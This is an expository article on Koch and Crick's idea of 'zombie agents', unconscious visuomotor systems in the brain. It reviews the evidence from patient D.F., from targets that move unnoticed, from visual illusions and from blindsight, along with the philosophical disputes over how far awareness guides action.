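# "The zombie within": Koch and Crick on unconscious sensorimotor agents

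## What Koch and Crick claimed, and what they meant by a zombie

In the neuroscience of consciousness, a zombie agent is a brain system that turns sensation into rapid, stereotyped movement without the person being aware of what it does. Christof Koch and Francis Crick named these systems in *On the zombie within*, a one-page essay published in *Nature* on 21 June 2001. Consciousness, or awareness, here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain.

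Most people who type all day, for example, cannot say which finger they use for the letter f. They have to mime the movement to find out that it is the left index finger, even though they type the letter without thinking about it. *Be Aware of Your Inner Zombie* (Porterfield, 2010) reports this example from Koch, along with a more dramatic one. Koch was running on a trail when his right leg suddenly lengthened its stride and carried him over a rattlesnake sunning itself where his foot was about to land. By his own account, he acted before he saw the snake or felt any fear.

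Koch, a biophysicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), took up consciousness in 1988, when most scientists did not think it a proper subject for research. Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had by then been thinking about the brain for about fifteen years. The two worked together until Crick died in 2004. They were looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, which they defined in *A framework for consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 2003) as the smallest set of neural events that gives rise to a specific aspect of a conscious percept, such as its colour or movement. They put off the question of why any neural event should feel like something, hoping that a good description of the correlates would make it easier to answer, much as the shape of the double helix had suggested how genes copy themselves.

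One way to look for the neural correlates of consciousness is to hold the picture constant and change the experience. With the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and the graduate student Gabriel Kreiman, Koch recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who saw a separate screen with each eye. A picture stayed on one screen, and then a different picture flashed on the other and drove the first out of awareness, although the first was still on its screen. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe that had fired for the first picture then fired much less, so their activity followed what the patient saw rather than what was on the screen.

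Zombie agents offer a different comparison, between two brain processes that both lead from the eye to skilled behaviour, only one of them conscious. If a person responds well to something without experiencing it, the brain activity that produced the response is not enough for experience. In a Caltech press release on his 2004 book, Koch asks what separates neuronal activity that goes with consciousness from activity that bypasses it. This comparison would be close to ideal for answering that question.

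### The definition

By "unconscious", Koch and Crick meant "any neuronal activity that does not give rise to conscious sensation, thought or memory". This definition is broad enough to include activity in the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons. Losing the cerebellum severely impairs coordination but leaves visual experience almost unchanged. Zombie agents are a narrower category, and Koch and Crick listed their hallmarks. Their behaviour is stereotyped, meaning that the same kind of input produces the same kind of movement. Each agent is limited to one sort of job, such as moving the eyes or shaping the hand, and acts immediately on what the senses deliver.

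They also called these agents "online systems", a term they took from the neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale. An online system uses information as it comes in to guide a movement that is under way or about to begin, and does not keep a description of the scene for later. For example, closing a hand on a cup requires the cup's current position relative to the hand, not its position a minute ago.

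Milner and Goodale had linked this way of working to one of the brain's visual pathways. Visual signals reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, and two main pathways lead forward from there. The ventral stream runs down to the temporal lobe, and damage to it tends to leave people unable to recognise things. The dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobe and helps to guide movement. In 2003 Crick and Koch placed the visual zombie agents "probably" in the dorsal stream, and conscious vision mainly in the ventral stream together with the early visual areas beyond V1. In support, they noted that there was no recorded case of purely parietal damage abolishing conscious vision altogether. They did not treat the division as absolute, because parietal activity can direct attention, which alters activity in the ventral stream and so what a person sees.

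### Four neighbours of the idea

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that is physically and behaviourally identical to a human but has no experience at all. Robert Kirk brought the term into the debate in 1974, and David Chalmers made it famous in 1996 with the argument that if such a being is even possible, the physical facts alone do not settle the facts about consciousness. Koch ended his book *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004) with an invented interview, also printed in the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science*, in which he said that this radical zombie did not strike him as very useful. He and Crick had borrowed the catchy word for something more modest.

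A philosophical zombie does everything a person does, and its brain matches a person's neuron for neuron. A zombie agent does only a few things, and it interested Koch and Crick because they expected its neurons to be doing something different from those behind conscious sight. Finding zombie agents in the brain would therefore be no evidence that philosophical zombies are possible, and zombie agents could exist even if philosophical zombies were proved impossible. People do confuse the two. Macmillan's *Zombies*, a passage in a psychology textbook, goes straight from an account of human-like beings without feelings to Koch and Crick's line "Why aren't we just big bundles of unconscious zombie agents?" Koch and Crick were asking how a brain gets its work done, which is a sensible question whether or not one finds Chalmers's philosophical zombies conceivable.

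Reflexes are a closer comparison. When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the spinal cord can produce the kick on its own. Koch called zombie behaviours "cortical reflexes". They are quick and automatic like the knee jerk, but they draw on the cortex and can use detailed sensory information. His example in *The Quest for Consciousness* is reaching for a glass of water, where the arm extends and the hand opens automatically, guided by vision. Unlike the knee jerk, many zombie behaviours are learned through practice. Koch's list includes tying shoelaces and playing tennis.

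Koch and Crick credited Nietzsche and Freud with popularising the idea that a part of the mind controls behaviour while staying closed to introspection, but they dismissed the Oedipus complex, penis envy and the Id as "mere myths that lack objective standing". A zombie agent turns an input into a movement and has no repressed wishes. Koch later gave Freud more credit, telling Porterfield that Freud's central insight was that people are not conscious of most of what goes on in their brains. According to Caltech, he also came a little closer to Freud's subject matter in the book, where he speculated that a smell might trigger aggressive or sexual behaviour through a zombie agent. The definition doesn't rule this out, but such behaviour is very different from catching a pencil as it rolls off a table.

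Finally, a zombie agent is part of a person, not a whole person. In a healthy person, zombie agents and conscious systems run side by side. Koch explains in *The Quest for Consciousness* that you see the glass you reach for because of activity in a different system from the one that steers your hand. He thought that a snail or a roundworm might be only a bundle of zombie agents, in which case it would have no conscious experience. Porterfield reports that Koch said zombie agents handle about 90 percent of human activities. That figure is best not taken literally, since there is no agreed way to count activities.

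Koch and Crick's use of the zombie metaphor is the best known, but others were already using it for much the same material. The philosopher Ullin T. Place gave a chapter a similar title to their essay's, *Consciousness and The Zombie Within* (2000). It dealt with blindsight, the ability of some patients with damage to V1 to respond to things they report not seeing. The chapter came out in November 2000, seven months before the essay, in *Beyond Dissociation* (2000), a collection that Yves Rossetti and Antti Revonsuo edited. The same book included "The Zombies Among Us", a chapter by Revonsuo and three colleagues.

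### What sets the neurons apart

Koch and Crick drew their evidence from a brain-damaged patient, D.F., whose hand adjusts to shapes she cannot see; from healthy volunteers whose reach follows a target that has moved without their noticing; and from people who carry out complicated routines while sleepwalking or during certain epileptic seizures. They closed by asking why a brain with so many zombie agents is conscious at all, and how the neurons at work in a zombie agent differ from those at work in conscious behaviour. Their tentative answer to the first question, which Science Frontiers (2001) quoted that autumn, was that consciousness makes planning possible.

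"The zombie within" suggested that neurons might fire in synchrony during conscious activity but not during the activity of zombie agents. The idea came from a proposal, made eleven years earlier, about how the brain ties together the features of one object. When a red Ferrari drives past a pedestrian walking a dog, neurons in different places respond to the car's colour, shape, motion and noise, and others respond to the dog. The brain has to keep track of which responses belong together. Two German groups, under Wolf Singer and Reinhard Eckhorn, had found that neurons in the visual cortex of cats sometimes fire in step, at around 40 cycles a second (40 Hz). Crick and Koch (1990) proposed that attention ties an object's features together by making the relevant neurons oscillate in rough unison, probably at 40 to 70 Hz, and that this oscillation then puts the object into short-term memory.

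By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that synchronised firing was sufficient for consciousness, and in *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004) Koch wrote that they no longer believed 40 Hz oscillations were necessary for it either. On their newer view, neurons form "coalitions" whose members excite one another. These coalitions compete for dominance, and the winner embodies what the person is conscious of. Synchronised firing helps a new coalition beat its rivals. It may not occur when there are no serious rivals, as when someone looks at a single bar in an empty field, and a coalition that has already won may not need it. Synchrony therefore cannot distinguish a zombie agent from the rest of the brain, because conscious activity can lack it and other activity can have it.

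Later evidence has not revived the stronger claim. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed clearly visible faces, objects and letters to 256 people for up to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity. Koch, a co-author, had by then adopted integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure. The team used that theory to predict that areas at the back of the cortex would stay in synchrony for as long as the experience lasted, but they did not. The synchrony the team found was brief, and on their main measure it was at low frequencies and mostly a by-product of the initial response to the picture. This is a problem for the theory, but it would have bothered the Crick and Koch of 2003 much less, since they had guessed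 that synchrony could lapse once a coalition of neurons had won. Because everyone saw every picture, the experiment could not test whether synchrony separates seeing from not seeing.

Crick and Koch's proposal about the direction in which signals travel has lasted better. When something new comes into view, activity first sweeps up through the visual areas to a high level, possibly at the front of the brain. They took this sweep to be unconscious and suggested that a zombie agent might be nothing more than a wave of activity that travels from the senses to the muscles and then dies out. In conscious perception, signals also flow back down. Activity in the higher areas becomes conscious first, which gives the gist of the scene, and the lower areas then fill in the detail. Because signals travel in both directions, the activity can sustain itself above some threshold, like a standing wave.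 The account is attractive partly because it would explain the hallmarks of zombie agents, since a single pass is fast and leaves little opportunity for any response except the one the wiring already provides.

This answer also differs from the anatomical one. "Dorsal" and "ventral" describe where the activity is, while "feed-forward" and "two-way" describe how it flows, and the two distinctions need not match. When an experimenter flashes a word for a few hundredths of a second between meaningless patterns, people often fail to see it, yet temporal areas can still process its meaning. This unconscious activity is well outside the dorsal stream, as one would expect if the direction of flow is what matters.

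More than twenty years later, half of the proposal is close to orthodoxy. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) write of a "large consensus" that the first feed-forward sweep, which takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the top of the sensory system, is unconscious. Theorists disagree about what must happen next for a stimulus to become conscious. Some hold that feedback within the sensory areas is enough, others that the information must then spread to a wide network that includes the frontal and parietal lobes. Rimsky Robert and colleagues tested this with hidden words. About a fifth of a second after each word disappeared, participants heard a spoken word that was either related to it ("porcupine" after "hedgehog") or unrelated. A related word made them better at detecting and naming the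 hidden word, but no better at reporting its position on the screen or whether it had been in capitals. The meaning seems to have reached awareness after the visual detail was lost, which favours the wider network.

The other half, that two-way flow marks the conscious mode, looks too simple. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked 30 volunteers to spot an illusory triangle in a fast stream of images. They made the triangle hard to see either by masking it or by showing it while attention was still occupied by an earlier target, and adjusted the difficulty until people did equally badly in both conditions. They could still read simple contrast from the electrical activity on the scalp at around 80 milliseconds nearly as well as ever, which fits an intact first sweep. Between 200 and 250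 milliseconds, when the signal probably reflects local feedback, masking impaired it more than inattention did. Only a later signal, after about 375 milliseconds, fell equally in both conditions, as the volunteers' performance had. So a fair amount of local feedback can occur without helping anyone see the triangle. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of theories of consciousness, raises the same difficulty more generally: feedback is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness.

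According to *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which combined scalp recordings with brain imaging, feedback also starts early, shaping activity in the early visual cortex by about 100 milliseconds. Reaching for a glass takes several times as long. A zombie agent could therefore be feed-forward only along its own route from eye to hand, while signals travel in both directions around it throughout the movement. Noorman, Rimsky Robert and their colleagues did not measure that route, since their participants judged triangles and words on a screen and did not reach for anything.

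## Acting on what one does not see: patient D.F., moving targets and illusions

The best-known evidence about reaching and grasping comes from a Scottish woman known as D.F. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her while she was showering. She came out of her coma unable to recognise everyday objects, her friends or her husband by sight. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes the lasting result as visual form agnosia, an inability to see the shape, size or orientation of things. She cannot tell a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area.

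Milner and his colleagues tested D.F. with an upright disc that had a large slot, set at a different angle each time. Her reports of the angle had little or nothing to do with the real one. But she had no difficulty reaching out to put her hand or a card through the slot, and video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as she began to reach. Goodale and his colleagues then asked her to hold a card and turn it to match the slot while keeping her arm still. She could not do this, although she posted the same card accurately. Her trouble was therefore not just in finding words for what she saw, since in the matching task she answered with her hand. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes both experiments.

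Her grasping shows the same pattern. When people reach for an object, they open their finger and thumb wider than the object, reach the maximum opening about three quarters of the way there, and then close them. The maximum opening increases with the object's width, which is called grip scaling. In an invented example, three blocks are 20, 30 and 40 mm wide. A healthy person's grip might open to 50, 58 and 66 mm, or 0.8 mm more for each extra millimetre of block. D.F.'s might open to 52, 58 and 64 mm, or 0.6 mm more per millimetre. But if she held up her finger and thumb to show how wide each block looked, she might give 41, 30 and 42 mm, which are almost unrelated to the blocks' actual widths.

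The real blocks differed in width and length but had the same surface area, weight, colour and texture, so only their shape distinguished them. Whitwell and colleagues found that, over two decades of such tests, D.F. consistently opened her grip wider for wider blocks, though her grip increased less with width than other people's did. Her estimates of width remained at chance.

Koch and Crick overstated D.F.'s deficit when they wrote that she denies seeing the object. She sees a block's colour and texture, and can decide to pick it up because she sees that it is there. She does not experience its shape, so her grasp is evidence of unconscious vision only in how it fits that shape. In her case, the zombie agent fills in the details of an action that she chose consciously.

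It also seems to work only in the present. In 1994 Goodale and his colleagues showed D.F. an object, took it away, and asked her to show how she would have picked it up. After 2 seconds her grip no longer scaled with the object's size, whereas healthy people's grip still did after 30 seconds. D.F. could mime well enough in other ways. She opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, and with her eyes closed she could show a width of 5 cm as accurately as anyone else. According to Whitwell and colleagues, healthy people rely on a memory of what they saw, and D.F. has no such memory because she never saw the object's shape. One would expect an online system to behave this way, and Koch's later delay test for consciousness relies on this kind of result.

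### The dispute over touch and delay

Thomas Schenk suspected that D.F. grasped blocks better than she judged their width only because grasping let her touch them. Each time she grasped a block she felt how wide it was, and she might have used that feedback to make up for poor vision on later attempts. Estimating width usually gave her no such feedback. For *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), Schenk showed her cylinders in a mirror and had her reach behind it, to where the reflected cylinder appeared to be. She grasped normally when a real cylinder was there, but when nothing was there her grip no longer scaled with the cylinder's width, although she could see the reflection just as well. If Schenk was right, D.F. is much weaker evidence for a zombie agent, since she would be using the same impaired vision to grasp and to judge width, and touch would explain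 why she grasped better.

In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues answered by keeping the cylinder behind the mirror the same width on every trial while varying the width of the cylinder D.F. saw in the mirror. She could therefore learn nothing by touch about the width of the cylinder she saw. Her grip still followed the visible width, within the range of healthy people. Handling objects after estimating their width did not improve her estimates. The team added that Schenk's cylinders had differed in overall size, which gave D.F. a clue to their width that the matched blocks did not.

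This is a convincing answer to the idea that D.F. learns the widths by touch. It doesn't explain why she fails when her fingers close on empty air, so the team had to add to the theory. They proposed that the dorsal stream takes proper control of a grasp only if the hand touches something at the end, and that otherwise people are miming. Independent evidence supports this. In *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) found that healthy people's grasps also start to look mimed when there is nothing to touch. D.F. can scale her grip when she reaches beside an object and touches only the table.

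But the same reasoning weakens the delay result. In the 1994 experiment the object had gone by the time D.F. moved, so its absence, rather than the 2-second delay, might have caused her failure. Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, made this point and returned to the slot task, in which the target stays in place. D.F., by then 57, looked at the slot for 1.5 seconds before special glasses blocked her view. Three seconds later she posted the card as accurately as ten women of about her age did.

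In another version the slot was a white bar on a computer screen. When the glasses blocked everything, D.F. again did as well as the others after the delay. When only the bar disappeared and the screen and room stayed visible, she did worse than they did. Seeing their surroundings had made the others more accurate, presumably because they could remember the bar's position relative to the screen, but it had not helped D.F. This fits an earlier proposal in Schenk (2006), *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F*, that her difficulty is with where things are relative to one another and not with conscious vision as such.

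Schenk and Hesse (2017), in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, called the idea of a dorsal stream without memory "no longer tenable", citing recordings in which monkeys' parietal neurons kept firing for several seconds after the target disappeared. But Milner's review reports that, in healthy people, magnetic pulses to a ventral area involved in seeing shape disrupted only delayed grasps, while pulses to a parietal grasping area disrupted both delayed and immediate ones. So memory of the object's shape probably helps with delayed grasping, but D.F.'s posting shows that not every unconsciously guided movement fails after a couple of seconds.

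### How good a case is D.F.?

Her movements are not quite normal. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her older results with those of 20 new volunteers and found her slightly but reliably worse at posting cards and at choosing where to put her fingers on pebble-like shapes. Her deficit in judging the same things was still far larger. She also has trouble with anything complicated. When Goodale's group asked her to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time and was usually off by about 90 degrees when she failed, as if only one of the two bars were guiding her hand. Such limits are a problem for the view that the dorsal stream alone controls grasping, but less of one for Koch and Crick, who described zombie agents as narrow in what they can do.

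The damage to her brain is also less confined to the ventral stream than early accounts suggested. It has destroyed the shape-sensitive area of that stream on both sides, but her parietal lobes are damaged too, and she misses badly when she points at things away from where she is looking. Schenk and Hesse note that nearly all the visual areas measured in a 2013 scan were thinner than in healthy people, and ask whether it makes sense to describe her as having selective ventral damage. However, the parietal area most closely tied to grasping is still active when she grasps. A patient known as R.V., who had parietal damage on both sides, showed the reverse pattern. She could tell irregular shapes apart but put her fingers in the wrong places, so the objects often slipped from her grip.

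Ganel and Goodale, in *Still holding after all these years*, have since defended the contrast between what D.F. can do and what she can report. Critics have shown that this contrast is less pure than the textbook version, but they have not eliminated it. The textbook version also persists. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, a more recent review, still describes her as posting cards "flawlessly". D.F. is also one person with widespread brain damage, so it matters a good deal whether healthy people ever act on something they do not see.

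### Targets that move unnoticed

People can respond to a change they do not see, and the simplest way to show this is to move a target while their eyes are moving, when they are bad at noticing small shifts. In 1986 Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc asked volunteers to point at a light that sometimes jumped to a new place while their eyes were on the way to it. The volunteers did not notice the jump and could not see their own hand, but they still pointed to the new position.

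Chua and Enns (2005), in *What the hand can't tell the eye*, found a sharper mismatch between pointing and perception. Nine students pointed as fast as they could at a red light with a green light above it. While their eyes were moving, one of the two lights jumped by 2 cm. Independently of the jump, one or both lights might go out for a tenth of a second, which tends to make people think that a light has moved. The students pointed toward the red light's real position, landing 13 mm short of the original spot when the light had jumped nearer and 19 mm beyond it when the light had jumped farther away. But if only one light had gone out, they said that it was the one that had jumped, even when it had not moved.

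To test whether the students could have used the information in their hand if they had tried, Chua and Enns told eight new volunteers to stop pointing as soon as they saw the target jump. When the target alone blinked, the volunteers halted or tried to halt on more than 90 percent of trials, equally often whether or not the target had moved. When the target jumped but only the other light blinked, they halted or tried to halt less than 10 percent of the time, while pointing correctly at the new position. Most of them finished pointing before they reacted at all.

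The result is very clear for trials with a misleading blink. But when neither light blinked, the students in the first experiment were right 59 to 71 percent of the time about which light had jumped, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They evidently saw some of the movement, and a blink may have outweighed it. The experiment shows that people can point correctly while seeing the scene wrongly, but it is weaker evidence that the information guiding the hand can never reach awareness.

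Koch, by contrast, did see the rattlesnake he leapt over, but too late for seeing it to have helped. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, measured this kind of delay. Volunteers reached for an object that sometimes moved just as they set off, and called out "Tah!" when they noticed it move. The hand's acceleration peaked after 107 milliseconds when the object moved, compared with 120 when it stayed put, so the correction had already begun by then. The call came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, over 300 milliseconds later than the correction. Each response took just as long when the volunteers did it alone, so neither slowed the other.

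It is hard to say how much of the gap is a delay in awareness. Producing a sound takes time, so the volunteers must have noticed the movement somewhat before they called out, and Castiello and his colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the call marks awareness. The gap also varies with the task. In *Measuring time to awareness* (1991), an object seemed suddenly to grow, and the call came only 150 milliseconds after the hand had begun to adjust. Still, the hand starts to correct in about a tenth of a second, which leaves very little time for conscious sight to have caused the correction.

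People also don't have full control over these corrections. Pisella and colleagues (2000) found that when a target moved, volunteers' hands sometimes swerved towards it even though their instructions were to do something else. This is a good example of what Koch and Crick meant by stereotyped behaviour.

### How much of what we do is like this?

The philosopher Andy Clark used D.F. and similar cases to attack the common-sense view that conscious vision is what normally guides fine movements. Another philosopher, Christopher Mole, replied that the evidence does not show this. Wu, in *The Case for Zombie Agency*, tried to settle how much it does show by separating three claims about everyday actions such as picking things up:

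- On the minimal thesis, some of the visual representations that directly guide these actions are unconscious.
- On the strong thesis, most of them are.
- On the total thesis, every mental representation that guides these actions is unconscious, so that a philosophical zombie could act just as we do.

Wu defends the minimal thesis with an experiment by Angela Haffenden and Goodale on the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks smaller when large circles surround it and larger when small circles do. Volunteers saw two equal discs that looked unequal. In one task they picked up a disc, and in the other they first showed its width with finger and thumb. The lights went out as soon as the hand began to move. The volunteers' estimates followed the illusion, but the maximum opening of their grip did not differ significantly between the disc that looked small and the one that looked large. From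 this Wu argues as follows:

1. When the reach begins, the visual representation that guides the hand gives the disc a certain size, x.
2. At the same moment, the conscious representation behind the person's estimate gives it a different size, y.
3. Suppose that the representation guiding the hand is conscious too.
4. Then the person has two conscious representations of one disc at the same time, as x and as y.
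5. Conscious experiences that a person has at one time form a single experience, so the person experiences the disc as both x and y.
6. Things look the way conscious vision represents them.
7. So the disc should look as if it had two sizes at once.
8. It does not.
9. The representation guiding the hand is therefore unconscious.

Mole objected that the grasps and the estimates happened at different times, so nobody has shown that one person had both representations at once. Wu replies that the displays, the viewing conditions and the darkness were the same in both tasks, and that psychologists routinely compare tasks in this way. Mole also suggested that people could experience both sizes without noticing a contradiction, because they understand one of them only as "this wide", through the shape of their own hand. Wu answers that the lights were already out before the hand took shape, so the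 visual information guiding it must have been in place before there was any gesture for "this wide" to refer to.

Some evidence from D.F. supports Mole's view. Schenk and Milner, in *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in a patient*, found that she could tell a square from a rectangle better than chance when she was about to reach for the shape, even if she answered before her arm moved. Mole takes this to mean that preparing to act gives her a visual experience of shape. Wu thinks she may instead be sensing the movement her brain is preparing, which would be an experience but not a visual one. The finding is compatible with both views, but it shows that information used for grasping can sometimes help with a judgement.

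Wu's argument is weakest at its first premise. Two grips may differ even if a study finds no significant difference between them. Chua and Enns, who accept that separate systems guide the hand and conscious sight, say the illusion's effects on the two differ by only a few percentage points. In 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues ran the Ebbinghaus task with 144 people in four laboratories and found that the illusion does affect grasping. If it affects grasping about as much as conscious sight, there may be no x and y to contrast.

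Wu notes that the argument for the minimal thesis also works for targets that move unnoticed, so it does not need the illusion. The experiment by Chua and Enns suits it better. The hand goes to the target's new position while the person says that the target stayed where it was, and the target certainly doesn't look as if it both moved and stayed still. Mole's objection about timing also has less force here, because Chua and Enns recorded the pointing and the report on the same trials.

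Wu concludes that the evidence supports only the minimal thesis. Even Milner and Goodale hold that the ventral stream helps set fingertip force and contributes to delayed, awkward or unfamiliar actions. Wu therefore thinks it misleading to call people zombie agents. This objection does not apply to Koch and Crick's usage, in which a zombie agent is a system inside a person. Such systems exist if the minimal thesis is true.

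The evidence is not enough to support Koch's figure of 90 percent, which goes well beyond even the strong thesis. One of his examples in Porterfield's article is rock climbing, where he makes nearly all his moves without thinking about them. But a climber who does not think about a hold may still see it, and may be using what he sees. To count the move as the work of a zombie agent, one would have to show that conscious sight was not guiding his hand. Laboratory experiments have shown this only for a few kinds of movement, mostly quick corrections and simple grasps.

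Kozuch (2015), in *Dislocation, Not Dissociation*, doubts that such experiments could settle the matter on their own. A defender of conscious control can always say that the person has the supposedly missing experience but cannot report it. The philosopher Morgan Wallhagen, for instance, argued that D.F. must experience shapes, because anyone who sees patches of colour must also see where they end. Clark replied that an experience has to be available to the person for reasoning and choice, but Kozuch thinks this is a point about how we use the word "conscious", not about what D.F. experiences.

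Kozuch nevertheless agrees with Clark that conscious vision does not normally guide the hand directly, and argues for this from anatomy. If the brain areas that produce conscious vision are different from those that drive movement, then any experience of shape that D.F. has but cannot report does not guide her grip. The argument works even if she has such experience, but it requires knowing which areas produce conscious vision. It would have been circular for Koch and Crick to use it, because they wanted zombie agents to help them find those areas.

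## Is awareness really absent? Blindsight, sleepwalking, seizures and skill

Kozuch's worry that people may have experiences they cannot report applies to every supposed zombie agent. Koch and Crick had to assume that someone who does not report an experience did not have one. But people can also fail to report an experience because they forgot it, were attending to something else, or found it too faint or strange to call seeing.

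### Blindsight

Koch and Crick's essay does not mention blindsight, although it is now the standard example of unconscious vision. Damage to V1 on one side of the brain leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Some of these patients can still answer questions about what is there when forced to guess.

Werth (2022), in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, describes a 34-year-old man known as HU, who had lost the right half of his visual field in a car accident. Experimenters sounded a tone to mark each interval in which a spot of light might appear there. In half of the intervals, the light came on for half a second. HU insisted that he never saw it, but his guesses about whether it had appeared were right on 99 percent of 290 trials. The experimenters measured stray light to rule it out as a cue.

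They then tested how much HU knew about his own ability. Half the time the light appeared in the same place as before, and half the time in a place where he had shown no ability to detect anything. He was to say "no" if he was convinced he could not detect a light, "weak" if he had even the faintest idea that he could, and "good" if he was fairly sure. He never said "good". His "no" and "weak" answers matched the light's location on 61 percent of 300 trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. He apparently had some sense of when his guesses were informed, but it was very poor given that he had been right 99 percent of the time.

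Reaching and grasping are much closer than guessing to what Koch and Crick meant by zombie agents, because guessing is slow and the patient chooses the answer deliberately. In *Grasping the non-conscious*, Whitwell, Striemer and colleagues (2011) studied a woman who was blind in the right half of her visual field. Her grip scaled with the width of objects there when she reached for them at once, but not after a delay. Whitwell (2010) reports in *Preserved grip scaling to unseen objects following a unilateral lesion to V1* that she had a small remnant of V1 at the back of the brain, but that it did not respond during a brain scan. This weakens the common objection that a surviving island of V1 might explain such findings. The scan did show surviving routes from the eye to the cortex that bypass V1.

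A delay had a similar effect in another patient. Striemer, Chapman and Goodale (2009), in *"Real-time" obstacle avoidance in the absence of primary visual cortex*, placed obstacles in a man's blind field, and he took account of their position as he reached. When he had to wait two seconds without vision before reaching, he no longer did. This looks like the online control that Koch and Crick described, but it may not be common. Ross, Schenk and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding unseen obstacles*, tried to replicate the finding in six patients with damage to V1 but intact subcortical routes. All six avoided obstacles on their good side, but none did so reliably on their blind side.

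Another patient, M.C., has damage to V1 on both sides and to much of the ventral stream. An object casts a smaller image on the retina when it is farther away, and M.C.'s estimates of its size shrink with the image. But her grip stays close to the object's real size, according to *Grip Constancy but Not Perceptual Size Constancy Survives Lesions of Early Visual Cortex*. The positive evidence on reaching and grasping is striking, but it comes from a few individuals.

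### Weak sight or no sight?

A patient who says "I saw nothing" may have had no visual experience, or one too weak for them to call seeing. A person's response criterion is how strong an experience must be before they will say "I saw it." A cautious criterion can make weak sight look like blindness.

Suppose that a patient's visual system produces a signal that varies in strength from moment to moment, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average strength is 0 when there is no light and 2 when there is one. The patient says "I saw it" whenever the signal is above some cut-off:

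| Cut-off | Lights reported, per 100 | False reports, per 100 blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 84 | 16 |
| 3 (cautious) | 16 | about 0.1 |
| 4 (very cautious) | 2 | almost none |

Now the experimenter presents two intervals, only one with a light, and asks which one had it. The patient can pick the interval with the stronger signal, so the cut-off no longer matters, and he will be right about 92 percent of the time. With a cut-off of 4, he seems blind on the first test but sees well on the second, although the signal is the same in both.

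The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that real blindsight works like this, and that the patients do see, but their vision is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that they do not acknowledge it. Much of his evidence comes from GY, a man who lost nearly all of V1 on the left side in a traffic accident when he was eight. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about neutral when he chose between two intervals, but when he had to answer yes or no it was about two standard deviations more cautious, like the cut-off of 3 in the example.

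The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button whenever he saw something, he almost never pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press it whenever he was "aware" of something, he responded to lights across large parts of that field. GY has compared a moving stimulus there to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Such reports are hard to reconcile with an orthodox account on which damage to V1 abolishes visual experience.

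Results from graded scales also seem to support Phillips. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a patient, GR, who reported no awareness when she could answer only yes or no. When she used a four-point scale from no experience to clear experience, her above-chance performance seemed to depend on at least a vague experience. Chiara Mazzi and colleagues found something similar in another patient, SL. Some of the trials that SL would have called guesses turned out to involve a weak experience, and when she reported no experience, she did no better than chance.

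Michel and Lau point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that SL was at chance on four of the five tasks in that study and still reported awareness more than half the time. To explain how a patient knows which way a line is tilted, an experience would have to be of the tilt, not just of something being there. This is a good objection to treating any report of awareness as evidence for Phillips's view, but it does not explain why SL's success disappeared on trials without any experience.

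Michel and Lau put more weight on an experiment in which GY did equally well on both sides because the experimenters showed him weaker stimuli on his good side. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. He also bet money on his answers, and placed high bets equally often on both sides, so he does not seem to have been more cautious about the blind side. But his high bets on that side were a poorer guide to whether he was right.

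Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can recognise a red traffic light by its position, and someone with visual form agnosia, like D.F., can recognise it by its colour. Both get the right answer, but they see the light very differently. Likewise, GY may have an experience on his blind side that is good enough for the task but so odd that he won't call it seeing. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else the supposed experience does.

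The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Phillips thinks the signal behind a correct guess is conscious, and that the criterion governs only what the patient is willing to say. Michel and Lau think there may be a second criterion within perception itself, which a signal must pass before it produces any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people do not have faint experiences of elephants as a result. The cut-off of 4 in the invented example could be either kind of criterion, and the patient would give the same answers in both cases.

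Phillips prefers his view partly because it needs only one criterion and because changes in wording and response options affect what patients report. Michel and Lau answer with cases in which a shift in criterion looks perceptual. In one, researchers altered the activity of V1 neurons in mice, which changed how readily the animals responded but had little effect on how well they could tell signal from noise. The alterations came unpredictably from trial to trial, too fast for the mice to have changed their strategy. This shows that a second criterion is plausible, but not that GY's reports reflect one.

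Phillips could be right about GY even if zombie agents exist. He confines his argument to answers that patients choose deliberately, and says that fast movements are more plausibly under unconscious control. The grasping results are therefore better evidence for Koch and Crick than HU's 99 percent. The effect of the delay also supports their view, since even a weak experience of an object's width would probably leave some memory two seconds later. A graded report of awareness after each reach would be a more direct test.

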